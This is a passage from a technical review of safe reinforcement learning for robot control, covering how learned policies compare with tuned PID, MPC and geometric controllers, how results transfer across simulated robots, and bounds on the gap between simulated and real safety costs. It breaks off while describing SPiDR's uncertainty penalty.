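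The evidence on how well hyperparameter settings transfer is not encouraging. Eimer and colleagues write that the settings recommended by software libraries typically do not transfer well to other environments or algorithms. Spoor and colleagues found that the best multiplier depends strongly on the task and the cost limit. A real robot and its simulated copy are more alike than two different tasks, so transfer between them may be better than these results suggest. But Adkins and colleagues were somewhat surprised by how much the best settings varied across five fairly similar simulated robots.

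A team could test the reply without hardware. It would tune in one simulator, then train with the same settings in a second that has different friction, delays and sensor noise, counting every unsafe step. If the tuned settings fail in the second simulator, they could also fail on the real machine, and the team would then have to continue tuning on the machine itself.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) describes a method for tuning a controller on a real robot. The method builds a statistical model of how performance and safety depend on the controller's parameters, and tries only parameters that the model predicts are safe. It updates the model after each trial, which can expand the range of parameters available to try. This suits a controller with a few parameters that can be tested in one short trial. Testing hyperparameters in reinforcement learning requires a whole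 training run, which may include thousands of unsafe steps even with good settings.

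## Comparison with conventional controllers

A controller with few parameters is the easiest to tune safely on a real robot, and it is what an engineer would usually install. Brunke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that control theory was still the foundation of all robot applications. Anyone considering replacing such a controller with a learned policy needs to know how the two compare. Showing that a new method beats CPO and PPO-Lagrangian isn't enough, because all three might be worse than a well-tuned PID controller or MPC.

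### Two fields that rarely compare results

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) surveyed twelve representative papers on making a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) follow a path. Of the seven from reinforcement learning research, three did not compare their policy with a conventional controller. The other four did, but none had tuned the conventional controller for the task's objective or on moving paths. The five papers from control research included no learned controller. Kunapuli and colleagues attribute this partly to how little the two research communities overlap, and they accept that the earlier comparisons were made in good faith.

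The tools also discourage comparison. MPC needs the plant's equations of motion in a form a planner can use, and Safety Gym doesn't supply them. Researchers can add CPO to a results table with one library command, but to add MPC they must first derive a model. Control researchers have a different reason for comparing their controllers with each other. According to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), stability and constraint satisfaction were historically the main focus of MPC research, whereas stability theory is usually a minor concern in reinforcement learning. Researchers who prove a robust controller stable will naturally compare it with other controllers that have such proofs.

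Reiter and colleagues list 17 practical comparisons of reinforcement learning with model predictive control (MPC) from 2009 to 2024, in applications from power systems to greenhouses. The list includes general-purpose learning algorithms such as PPO, SAC and DDPG, but no algorithms for constrained problems, such as CPO or the Lagrangian methods. Most of the evidence therefore concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, and few people have tested whether safe reinforcement learning is safer than MPC.

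### safe-control-gym

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) released safe-control-gym, a set of simulated plants meant for both reinforcement learning and conventional controllers. It provides the usual reinforcement learning interface, along with the plant's equations, cost function and constraints in symbolic form for model-based controllers to use. The plants are a cart that must balance a pole, a quadrotor that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The task is either to hold a position or to follow a path. Users can add noise, push the plant or change its mass.

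The suite includes controllers from both fields. The simplest is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which approximates the plant by linear equations and computes the feedback rule that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. The suite also includes linear and nonlinear MPC, PPO, SAC, and PPO with a safety layer. GP-MPC, a learning-based controller, starts from a rough model and uses data to correct it. It also estimates how uncertain the correction is, and keeps further from the constraints where the uncertainty is large.

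Yuan and colleagues gave GP-MPC a model of the cart and pole whose parameters were 150% too high. It still balanced the pole almost exactly as LQR did with the true values. PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match GP-MPC's untrained performance, and GP-MPC reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to its reasonable starting model. With enough data, PPO and SAC caught up on balancing, and PPO caught up on following a path with the quadrotor.

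GP-MPC also needed far fewer training examples than PPO with a safety layer to stop violating the constraints. So did a learned safety filter based on a control barrier function, which defines the region the plant must stay in. After training, all three violated the constraints for a similar share of the time, while PPO without the layer did so more often. In another test, following the path exactly would have taken the quadrotor outside the permitted region. GP-MPC stayed within the limits by following the path less accurately, but PPO with its safety layer struggled to balance accuracy with the constraints.

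Needing less training data matters mainly if training is done on a real machine, because the policy crashes during the extra thousand seconds.

These results are more a demonstration of the suite than a ranking of the methods, because Yuan and colleagues did not try to find the best hyperparameters. They mention that larger batches made PPO's training more stable. A fair ranking would give each controller the same information, constraints, tuning effort and computing time, and each designer the same knowledge of the plant. Later comparisons show how much each of these factors can change the result.

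### Information and available controls

Liu and Huang (2025), in *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID*, simulated a drone that balances a ball on a beam. One end of the beam turns on a fixed joint, and the drone raises or lowers the other end by a rope to roll the ball to a target. The learned policy received eight numbers, including the ball's speed, the beam's angle and the drone's own vertical speed. The PID controller received only the ball's distance from the target and the first and second differences of that distance. Because the PID controller tended to oscillate, Liu and Huang also tested it with limits on the drone's vertical speed.

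They then trained new policies on the PID controller's three inputs. An episode counts as a success if the ball ends within 1 cm of the target.

| Controller | Inputs | Speed limit (m/s) | Success | Final error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 8 | none | 100% | 1.3 |
| PID | 3 | 0.1 | 100% | 1.9 |
| PID | 3 | 0.3 | 61% | 9.5 |
| PID | 3 | 0.5 | 14% | 30.3 |
| Learned policy | 3 | 0.1 | 90% | 5.7 |
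| Learned policy | 3 | 0.3 | 36% | 20.4 |
| Learned policy | 3 | 0.5 | 7% | 117.5 |

With the same inputs and the same speed limit, the learned policy had a lower success rate than PID every time. Liu and Huang conclude that its lead came from the richer observations, not from better optimisation or the network's ability to represent nonlinear rules. They seem right about the observations. It is less certain that the other two explanations can be ruled out, because a network with those three inputs can closely approximate the PID rule. If training produces a worse policy, it has failed to find a good one that the network could represent, which doesn't show that nonlinearity is useless.

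The experiment also lacks the most relevant baseline, a conventional controller that uses the beam's angle and the ball's speed. An engineer who could measure these would feed them to the controller, for instance with LQR. In the original comparison, the policy had eight measurements and the controller had three, so the result mostly shows the value of the extra sensors.

Comparisons can also give the two controllers different inputs to work with. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated process with three inputs called velocity, gain and shift. The controller must bring the output to a target while keeping energy use and wear low. A PID controller that set only the velocity, with the other two inputs fixed at zero, scored −291.56 (closer to zero is better). The best agent trained with TD3, a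 successor to DDPG, used all three inputs and scored −204.92. But this agent had learned to hold gain at −1 and shift at +1. With gain and shift fixed at those values, a retuned PID controller scored −203.46, slightly better than the agent.

All of the agent's advantage over the first PID controller therefore came from two constants. Gu and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI for manufacturing, present reinforcement learning as a way of discovering such settings. It did discover them here, but a much simpler search would have found them too. Both values are at the ends of the permitted range from −1 to +1. Trying −1, 0 and +1 for each input gives nine combinations, and the team's own PID search covered 100 settings. If each trial takes one 200-step episode, the whole search needs

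9 × 100 × 200 = 180,000 steps

whereas the 50 TD3 training runs took 1.75 million. A process whose best settings lie in the middle of the range, or change over time, would be a better advertisement for the learned agent.

The comparison also favored TD3, since −204.92 is its best result from 50 runs. The runs fell into two groups, good and very bad, and one of the failed runs drove the output to 100 when the target was 70.

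### Knowledge of the plant

A model predictive controller (MPC) that plans with the simulator's own equations can predict the simulated plant's response exactly, apart from random disturbances. Nobody can do this for a real machine, so the MPC is an unfairly strong baseline. A policy that loses to it may still be better than any MPC an engineer could build for the physical plant.

Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, measured how large this advantage can be. They compared an ordinary MPC, whose model ignores disturbances, with an "oracle" MPC that has the whole sequence of disturbances in advance. If the two have costs c_nom and c_oracle on the same run, the knowledge advantage is

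κ = average of (1 − c_oracle / c_nom)

so κ = 0 means that perfect knowledge brings no benefit. For a cart and pole with random noise on all four state variables, κ was 0.88. The oracle removed 88% of the cost on average, but only by using future noise values that no real controller could predict.

Schulte and colleagues then trained PPO and SAC on five problems and compared them with the ordinary MPC, tuning all three with the same automatic tool. They scored the controllers on the control objective, where lower is better, and did not count unsafe events separately.

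| Problem | What the MPC's model leaves out | MPC | Better learned agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | noise on the velocity | 101.4 | 103.5 | +2% |
| Cart and pole | noise on all states | 88.0 | 93.3 | +6% |
| Cart and pole | friction and an uneven track | 104.2 | 96.3 | −8% |
| Chemical reactor | true reaction rates | 1,332.1 | 1,345.5 | +1% |
| Quadrotor in a plane | airflow near the ground | 4.07 | 4.59 | +13% |

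Reinforcement learning beat MPC only on the uneven track, where all five SAC seeds did better. On the other four problems, none of the five seeds of the better reinforcement learning algorithm beat MPC. The explanation is plausible. The force from the track depends on where the cart is, so a policy can learn to anticipate it, which is impossible with random noise. The reactor responds so slowly that feedback corrects for the wrong reaction rates in time. Schulte and colleagues were proposing a test that predicts where reinforcement learning isn't worth trying, so they had some interest in seeing it lose where the test predicted it would. But they tuned both the reinforcement learning algorithms and MPC, which makes the result more convincing.

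Even the one win is over an MPC that did not learn the missing force, whereas a controller like GP-MPC would estimate it from data and add it to the model. Reiter and colleagues observe something similar in the earlier literature. Where the model was good, MPC did better in most comparisons, with costs 16% lower than for reinforcement learning in one case and less than 4% lower in two others. Some researchers claimed a win for reinforcement learning where the model was poor, but they had not tried robust control, which is designed for plants with uncertain models.

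In *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025), a TD3 policy trained for a million steps, with hyperparameters chosen by grid search, performed far worse than an MPC that had not yet been trained. The MPC's starting model was evidently good enough to make the comparison very one-sided.

Like MPC, a learned policy benefits from the simulator's equations when it trains for millions of steps in the simulator used for the final test, because it learns from exactly the right physics. Kunapuli and colleagues removed that benefit by training a policy and tuning a conventional controller in a simplified simulator, then testing both in one with realistic motors. The conventional controller was geometric, meaning that it uses a fixed formula to compute thrust and rotation from the errors in position and orientation. The highest possible reward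 was 15.

| Simulator used for training or tuning | Learned policy | Geometric controller |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified motors | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| Realistic motors | 13.1 | 12.6 |

A researcher who trained and tested the learned policy with realistic motors would report that it won by a small margin, while one who trained it with simplified motors would report that it performed very badly. The geometric controller's performance barely changed. But the learned policy coped better with another kind of error. When the drone's mass, inertia and thrust varied by up to 20%, it scored 13.3 even without having trained on such variation, against 12.0 for the geometric controller. A good test would give the MPC's designer and the policy's trainer the same imperfect model and then run both controllers on a plant that differs from it.

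### Tuning a PID controller

A badly tuned PID controller is a weak baseline that almost any method can beat. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (Sarhadi, 2025) shows how little can separate a bad PID controller from a good one. In its tests, a simulated underwater vehicle had to turn to a new heading. A simple controller of the PID family was among the fastest in the first test, which was easy. The same controller became unstable in the second, which required a 20° turn with limits on the rudder's angle and speed, a disturbance, sensor noise and some dynamics missing from the model.

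Sarhadi then added one parameter for anti-windup, a standard correction for when the actuator reaches its limit and can't carry out the full command. The corrected controller had the best tracking of all those in the table, which included an MPC that took the rudder's limits into account and a controller trained by DDPG.

| Second test | Settling time (s) | Overshoot | Total control effort | Total change in command | Extra delay tolerated (s) |
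|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained MPC | 3.82 | 3.1% | 97 | 102 | 1.95 |
| PID with anti-windup | 2.77 | 1.0% | 758 | 96,100 | 0.19 |
| DDPG | 5.60 | 9.0% | 353 | 34,700 | 0.41 |

Sarhadi ranks the constrained MPC first and the anti-windup PID close behind, though the order depends on how much rudder wear matters. PID turned the vehicle faster and more accurately than MPC, but its commands changed almost a thousand times as much in total, which would wear out a real actuator, and it tolerated only a tenth of the extra delay. Sarhadi notes that filtering could reduce the problem with noise. DDPG was slower and less accurate than either, though it withstood about an eightfold error in the strength of the plant's response, compared with roughly 1.5-fold for the other two. It also took several days to tune without a model of the vehicle. One plant and one trained DDPG controller are weak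 evidence for a general ranking, but they do show that beating a PID controller without anti-windup proves very little.

Drone research has a similar problem. Kunapuli and colleagues found that researchers often took the conventional controller from a commercial drone's firmware or tuned it by hand while the drone hovered, then tested it on fast paths. Many of these controllers also lacked feedforward, the part that uses the upcoming path to prepare for a turn. Learned policies, by contrast, had often trained on the same paths used in the test.

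To correct this, Kunapuli and colleagues used an automatic search to tune the geometric controller's eight parameters on the same reward and paths as the policy, and gave both controllers the next ten points of the path. Each correction brought the geometric controller closer to the maximum reward on the path-following task. In the final comparison, the learned policy scored 14.2 and the geometric controller 13.4 on an ordinary quadrotor. On a quadrotor with a rigid arm, the policy scored 13.6 and the geometric controller 13.8. Kunapuli and colleagues write that geometric control earns more reward, but this was true only on the quadrotor with the arm, and even there the gap was small compared with the variation between trials. "About equal" would be a more accurate summary. The policy recovered faster from a large initial error, while the geometric controller settled more exactly on the path.

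Equal tuning effort is harder to define between a learned policy and a PID controller than between two learning algorithms. Testing a PID setting takes much less time than a training run, so allowing thirty trials each would give the learned policy far more computing time, while allowing an hour each would give the PID controller many more trials. Neither rule is clearly right, so a paper should report both the number of trials and the computing time for each controller. The final test should also use conditions that were not used to tune either controller, since a search over PID settings can benefit from lucky runs just as a search over hyperparameters can.

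### Drone racing

The strongest evidence for reinforcement learning comes from drone racing, where small errors cause crashes. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with two leading MPC methods at flying a drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. The first, trajectory tracking, computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to follow it. The second, contouring control, is more flexible and uses MPC to make as much progress as possible along a given path.

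All three controllers used the same simple model of the drone for training or planning. The team tested them in that model with some random variation added, in a more realistic simulator, and on a physical drone.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
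| Physical drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

(Each entry gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.)

In the simple model, both MPC methods were faster than the learned policy when they succeeded. When the physics differed from the model, the learned policy was the fastest and most reliable. On a more powerful drone, it also beat three champion human pilots, though it had the advantages of a motion-capture system and a shorter reaction time.

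Song and colleagues then tested one possible explanation, that reinforcement learning is simply better at optimising. They trained a policy to follow the precomputed flight, using the same cost function as the MPC. The policy tracked the flight less accurately than the MPC in both simulators, which rules out that explanation for this task.

They next trained two policies with the same algorithm but different objectives. One had to follow the precomputed flight. The other received a reward at each step for getting closer to the next gate:

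reward = (previous distance to gate) − (current distance to gate) − 0.01 × (rotation speed)

with a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing. In the realistic simulator, the first policy failed and the second passed every gate. The fastest possible flight uses full thrust nearly everywhere, so a drone that falls slightly behind has no power left to catch up, and trying to return to the schedule can take it into a gate. A policy rewarded for progress has no schedule to return to. Ordinary MPC can't optimise this reward because it needs a smoother objective. Training with randomly varied thrust and drag makes the policy more robust still, but the two policies in this experiment had no such training, so the objective must explain much of the difference.

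This may also explain why Kunapuli and colleagues' policy collapsed when the motors changed, while Song and colleagues' policy held up. Only the first had learned to track a path. This is only a guess, because the two teams used different drones and simulators. Their results do agree that learning helps most when time is short. When Kunapuli and colleagues tested a drone with an arm on catching a thrown ball, the learned policy caught 65% and the geometric controller 30% with 0.79 seconds to act. With 1.99 seconds, they caught 99% and 97%.

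If the objective is what matters, a model-based controller with a better objective should perform as well as a learned policy. Later work from Song's laboratory, the Robotics and Perception Group, suggests that it can. The group's *Drone Racing* page describes a system that builds MPC into a reinforcement learning algorithm and matches the best learned policies at speeds of up to 21 metres per second. Engineers may soon be deciding which parts of an MPC to learn more than whether to use MPC or learning.

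Racing is an odd model for safety because it rewards flying close to the limit. Song and colleagues cite an earlier trajectory-tracking system that kept some thrust in reserve and completed all of its physical flights. Its average lap of 6.12 seconds was 14% slower than the learned policy's, but the learned policy failed in 15% of its flights on the same track. A company delivering parcels over a street should prefer the slower controller, even though a racing team would choose the learned policy.

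### Computing time and constraints

A learned policy needs a lot of computing before deployment and little afterwards, while MPC needs little beforehand but has to solve an optimisation problem at every time step. Reiter and colleagues point out that for nonlinear MPC the solving time often has no upper bound, and the solver may not return a usable plan at all. A simulator can hide the delay by pausing until the solver finishes, but a real drone keeps moving. Yuan and colleagues ran GP-MPC at a lower control rate to save time, and they suspect this made it more sensitive to noise in its commands. A fair test would run each controller on the machine's onboard computer and count a late command as a failure. It would also report training time, which matters if the plant changes often and the policy needs retraining.

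Constraints matter most for safety, but many comparisons leave them out. Schulte and colleagues compare a single control cost, and Gu and colleagues compare a weighted sum of error, energy and wear. In Sarhadi's study, the MPC had explicit limits on the rudder's angle and speed, while the DDPG controller had only a small penalty for using the rudder. Song and colleagues' policy also learned about collisions through a penalty. Such results show which controller does the task better, but a study can show which is safer only if it sets the same limits for both and counts how often each one breaks them.

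A fair comparison would be difficult in the usual safe reinforcement learning setting. A learned policy can take shortcuts through hazards and still respect the customary cost limit of 25. A model predictive controller (MPC) that treats the same hazards as forbidden has to go around them, so it will probably collect less reward even if it plans perfectly. In a standard results table, both controllers would count as safe and the learned policy would rank higher. Their rewards could be compared fairly if the policy were trained with a cost limit close to zero, or if the MPC were allowed to enter hazards for a penalty, tuned until both controllers had the same measured cost.

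## What tests on simulated systems can show

A controller that wins a fair comparison has done so on one plant, which in most papers exists only in a simulator. Applying the result to a real machine requires two inferences, one from the simulated plant to other plants (for instance, from a rolling robot to a legged one) and one from the simulator to the physical version of the same plant. Either inference can fail while the other holds, and they need different evidence.

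### From one robot to another

GUARD, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, is useful for the first inference because it changes the robot and keeps most other things the same. In its Goal task, each of nine robots has to reach a series of targets among eight hazards. The table below gives each method's final cost divided by the cost of unconstrained TRPO on the same robot, so a value above 1 means the safety mechanism made the robot less safe. The safety layer in the last column learns a linear model of how an action changes the next step's cost, then replaces each action with the nearest one the model predicts to be safe.

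| Robot | Controls | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 2 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Arm with three joints | 3 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Drone | 4 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 5 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Arm with six joints | 6 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Humanoid | 6 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1.23 |
| Ant (four legs) | 8 | 0.35 | 1.02 | 5.77 |
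| Walker (two legs) | 10 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 1.30 |

A paper that tested only the Point robot would report that all three methods cut cost by more than half, with little difference between them. On the Ant, the Lagrangian method does as well as it did on the Point, but CPO does not reduce cost, and the safety layer produces almost six times the cost of a policy with no safety mechanism.

Zhao and colleagues used only two seeds, so small differences in the table are not meaningful, but the Ant result is too large and consistent to dismiss. In three of the Ant's other tests (a Goal task with hazards that pursue the robot, pushing a ball, and chasing moving targets), cost with the safety layer was 4.0, 5.0 and 2.8 times that of unconstrained TRPO. On the three-joint arm, the same layer reduced cost by more than two thirds in each of the three tests.

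Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the linear model, which becomes inaccurate on a robot with highly nonlinear motion. A layer with a bad model can replace a harmless action with a harmful one. The number of controls alone doesn't predict where this happens, since the Walker has more controls than the Ant but a much milder problem. Zhao and colleagues also found no clear trend in reward or cost as the robots became more complex. An engineer therefore can't extrapolate from a method's results on an easy robot and a moderately hard one to a harder one.

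The amount of return lost to safety constraints also varies by robot. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 97% of the unconstrained return on the Point robot, 59% on the Ant and 28% on the six-joint arm. Averaging over a family of methods can hide the trade-off between reward and safety. Hierarchical methods had a favourable overall result on robot arms, but no single one did well on both measures on the three-joint arm. The safety layer had a return of only 4.2 and a cost of 0.5, while the unrolling safety layer had a return of 15.7 and a cost of 8.7. A Lagrangian method that learns a different multiplier for each state beat the average of the two on both measures, with a return of 10.1 and a cost of 3.3.

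How strict a cost limit is depends on the robot. In this task, the cost of unconstrained TRPO ranged from 1.7 on the drone to 23.9 on the three-joint arm, so a policy trained without a safety constraint would have met the usual limit of 25 on all nine robots.

### What a result on one cart-pole supports

Many control papers test on a single cart that balances a pole, or on a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. A good result shows that the method works as implemented and can satisfy the constraint on a plant with few variables and smooth motion. If the comparison was fair, it also shows that the method outperformed the others tested on that plant. That is enough to disprove a claim that no such method can work, but it is weak evidence of how the methods would rank elsewhere. The ranking can change even on the same plant. In experiments by Schulte and colleagues, learned agents did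 worse than MPC on a cart-pole with random noise but better on one with an uneven track.

More seeds do not help with this problem. A hundred training runs on a cart-pole give a precise estimate of performance on that cart-pole, and the number of plants is still one. In GUARD's Goal task, the safety layer raised cost on four of the nine robots. A team that picked one robot at random would have had a 5/9, or 56%, chance of missing the problem. With three robots the chance is

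(5 × 4 × 3) / (9 × 8 × 7) ≈ 12%

which is much better. But researchers don't pick robots at random. In GUARD, training took about seven hours on a simple robot and about 60 on a complex one, so a team with limited computing time will tend to choose the robots on which the safety layer works.

A narrow result can support a broader claim if it comes with an explanation that predicts where the method will fail. For example, the explanation for the safety layer's failure suggests testing a new robot by collecting some random actions, fitting the linear model, and measuring how well it predicts the cost of actions not used to fit it. If it predicts badly, the safety layer's success on an arm is no reason to expect it to work on the new robot.

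### How a field overfits to a shared suite

Researchers can adapt their methods to Safety Gym even though its random layouts stop a policy from memorising a route. They try ideas on the suite and publish the ones that raise the score, and the next team starts from the published method and its default settings. After several years, the surviving methods may suit the suite's robots and hazards particularly well.

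A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that researchers have proposed 50 methods, none of which is better than the baseline when averaged over all plants. Each method does better on some plants and worse on others, and its advantage over the baseline varies between plants with standard deviation s. The suite has three plants. The best of the 50 methods will then beat the baseline on the suite by about

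2.25 × s / √3 ≈ 1.3s

where 2.25 is the expected maximum of 50 standard normal draws. Unlike a gain from lucky tuning runs, this one would not shrink with new seeds, because the method really is better on those three plants. Other researchers could reproduce the result perfectly and still be misled about any fourth plant.

Testing on several suites helps only somewhat, because the suites are related. GUARD and Safety-Gymnasium both build on Safety Gym, keep its Goal task and hazards, and simulate their robots in MuJoCo. It would be more convincing if someone withheld a few robots while others developed their methods, then ran each finished method on those robots once. Until someone does this, it will be hard to tell how much of the reported progress is adaptation to the suite.

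### How a small simulator error adds up

The second inference, from a simulator to the physical plant, has a calculable worst case. Suppose the simulator's distribution over next states differs from the real one by at most ε in total variation, which means that the probability of any event, such as "the robot is now inside a hazard", differs by at most ε between the two. Suppose also that each of the T steps in an episode has a cost between 0 and 1.

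Imagine running the real plant and the simulator side by side, with the same policy and starting state. As long as both are in the same state, one can match up their random outcomes so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. By step t they have made t − 1 moves, so the probability that they have separated is at most (t − 1)ε. While they are together their costs are equal, and after they separate their costs differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up the steps gives

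|C_real − C_sim| ≤ Σ (t − 1)ε = εT(T − 1)/2

where C is the expected cost of an episode and the sum runs from t = 1 to T. With episodes of 1,000 steps and ε = 0.0001, the difference can be as large as

0.0001 × 1,000 × 999 / 2 ≈ 50

or twice the usual limit of 25. A simulator whose probabilities are never off by more than one in ten thousand could therefore report a cost of zero for a policy whose real cost is 50.

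Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that bounds of this type overcount. The simple version charges the full error at every step, even for runs that have already separated. They track only the share of probability on which the two systems still agree, which is at least (1 − ε)^t after t moves. With the same numbers, their argument gives

T − (1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε ≈ 48.3

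so the correction hardly matters here. It matters a great deal for worse simulators. With ε = 0.01, the simple formula allows a difference of 4,995, although an episode of 1,000 steps can't cost more than 1,000. The corrected figure is 900.

Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of systems that reach their bound exactly, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions. In a version of their example for costs, the simulator predicts that a robot will stay upright forever, but the real robot has a one in ten thousand chance of falling at each step, and every step after a fall is unsafe. The average cost of 48.3 comes from the roughly one episode in ten that contains a fall, with about 500 unsafe steps in each.

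The simple bound guarantees that a policy with zero simulated cost keeps its cost below 25 on the real plant only if ε is at most 0.00005. No one can verify that kind of accuracy for every state a legged robot might reach. Total variation is also a strict measure because it ignores distance. If the simulator and the plant are both deterministic and their next positions differ by a hundredth of a millimetre, the two distributions don't overlap, so ε is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

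As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use a measure that does take distance into account. Their bound on the real discounted cost has the form

C_real ≤ C_sim + (γL / (1 − γ)) · D

D is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions (how far one would have to move probability to turn one into the other), averaged over the states that the policy visits in simulation. L is how steeply expected future cost can change between nearby states. It can be very large if the robot is close to tipping over, where a difference of a few millimetres determines whether the rest of the episode is safe. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ / (1 − γ) is 99, so small errors still add up.

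### When the errors are small and when they are large

A simulator's errors usually do much less damage than the worst case. Many cancel out, since a simulator that puts the robot slightly too far left at one step may put it too far right at another. The policy corrects some of the rest by observing that the robot has drifted and steering it back. Most of the remaining errors occur far from any danger. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes how much the simulator differs from the world from how much a policy's performance differs between the two. A policy can perform well in the real world despite an inexact simulator if it is robust to the inaccuracies.

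Contact is one of the main sources of large errors. Real materials deform, and a foot can switch between gripping, slipping and leaving the ground. Simulators often replace this with contact at single points and a simplified law of friction, so a tiny error in force can decide whether the foot grips or slips. Delay matters most for fast machines. A drone flying at 20 metres per second moves a metre in 50 milliseconds, so a command based on a measurement that old may already be wrong. Some errors appear only when the robot is working hard. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a battery whose voltage drops under load, which reduces the available torque when the robot needs it most.

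Sensors are another common source of error, since many simulators give the policy exact positions. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a robot hand, lists camera calibration, changing light and hidden objects among the reasons real observations differ from simulated ones.

Training can make these problems worse, because a policy trained for millions of steps will find whatever brings reward in the simulator, including mistakes in the physics. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may perform well in simulation just by exploiting such inaccuracies. The same applies to cost. If the simulator underestimates the danger of one route and overestimates that of another, training will favour the first, so the errors in the places the policy visits no longer cancel out.

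The standard constrained problem also leaves no margin for error. When reward and safety conflict, the best policy uses the whole cost budget, because staying below the limit would reduce reward. If the limit is 25 and the policy's simulated cost is exactly 25, the policy will exceed the limit on the real machine if the simulator underestimates the cost at all.

A simulator can also become inaccurate over time. In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the real system changes after the simulator is calibrated. Data from normal operation only cover actions that the current policy takes, so recalibrating on them won't reveal a change that affects only other actions. Parikh and colleagues prove that the accumulated loss compared with the best fixed policy can grow with the square of the time in operation.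 They study business decisions such as restocking vending machines, but a robot whose joints wear out could have a similar problem. A different manoeuvre might now work better, but the robot's records wouldn't show it.

### A video game played through a camera

In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on equipment that costs less than $400, excluding the computers. Their agent plays the video game Breakout on another computer. It watches the screen through a camera and acts through a device that imitates a keyboard. They also built an intermediate version that uses the camera but, like the simulator, pauses the game until the agent chooses an action. In the full version, the game keeps running, and each key press lasts 116 milliseconds, or about seven frames.

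One agent was trained in each of the three systems for ten million steps. The scores in the table are scaled so that 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of an average human.

| Agent trained in | Tested in simulation | Tested with camera | Tested with camera and keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.6 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Camera version | – | 0.65 | – |
| Full version | – | – | 0.49 |

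The agent trained in the simulator lost more than 99% of its score, and the camera alone was enough to cause this. The camera's images were slightly blurred, darker and distorted, which would hardly bother a human player. The images still contained enough information to play the game, since the agent trained on them scored 0.65.

Zhou and colleagues then moved the cropped camera image up by five pixels. The two agents that had trained with a camera dropped to 0.02. Training on the physical system had therefore taught them to perform well only with the camera in one exact position. A robot that learned in the same way could fail if someone knocked its camera.

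This experiment measures score, not safety, on one game, using a standard algorithm and no attempt to prepare the agent for the change. Its result is probably close to the upper end of the effect a sim-to-real gap can have. By contrast, the drone-racing policy of Song and colleagues completed all its flights in a realistic simulator and 85% on a physical drone. These results differ too much for a reader to subtract a standard amount from a simulated score.

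### Domain randomisation

Researchers usually address differences between the simulator and the real machine with domain randomisation. They train in many versions of the simulator, with friction, mass, motor strength or delay drawn at random from chosen ranges. A policy that works in all of them has a better chance of working on a real machine whose exact values are unknown. In safe reinforcement learning, the natural extension is to require that the average cost over all the versions stay within the limit.

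A policy can satisfy a cost limit on average across simulators and still exceed it in many of them. Suppose a policy has a cost of 5 in half of the simulators and 40 in the other half. Its average cost is 22.5, which satisfies a limit of 25. If the real robot resembles the second half, the policy's cost is 40, which exceeds the limit.

Randomisation also can't correct an error that all the simulators share. As and colleagues prove this with a small example in which the policy chooses once between two actions. In every simulator, the first action leads to a costly but rewarding state with probability 1/2 + ε, and the second with probability 1/2. The cost limit is set so that the first action just satisfies it. On the real system, both probabilities are higher by ε. Every simulator is then within ε of reality, but the policy that earns the most reward within the limit in simulation breaks the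 limit on the real system. It exceeds the limit by only about 2% for ε = 0.01. The example therefore shows that satisfying the limit in every simulator doesn't guarantee satisfying it on the real system, but it doesn't show that large violations are likely.

As and colleagues trained policies in randomised simulators and ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. For the car, hitting an obstacle counted as more unsafe the greater the energy of the impact, and leaving the arena also counted as unsafe. For the Go1, a step was unsafe if any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can collide with each other. On both robots, policies trained with domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. The same happened on the Go1 when PPO replaced the original training algorithm.

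As and colleagues tried two obvious fixes for the car, randomising more widely and training with a stricter limit. In a simulated version of the task, they widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the limit in a test simulator with more realistic tyres and motors. On the physical car, they tested policies trained with a cost limit as low as zero. These policies had lower costs but were still not safe enough, partly because the training algorithm had failed to reach zero cost even in simulation.

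### What SPiDR's pessimism term changes

SPiDR keeps domain randomisation and adds a penalty for uncertainty. At each step of training, it takes the current state and action and asks several simulators with different settings to predict the next state. It then adds up how much their predictions vary:

new cost = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a)

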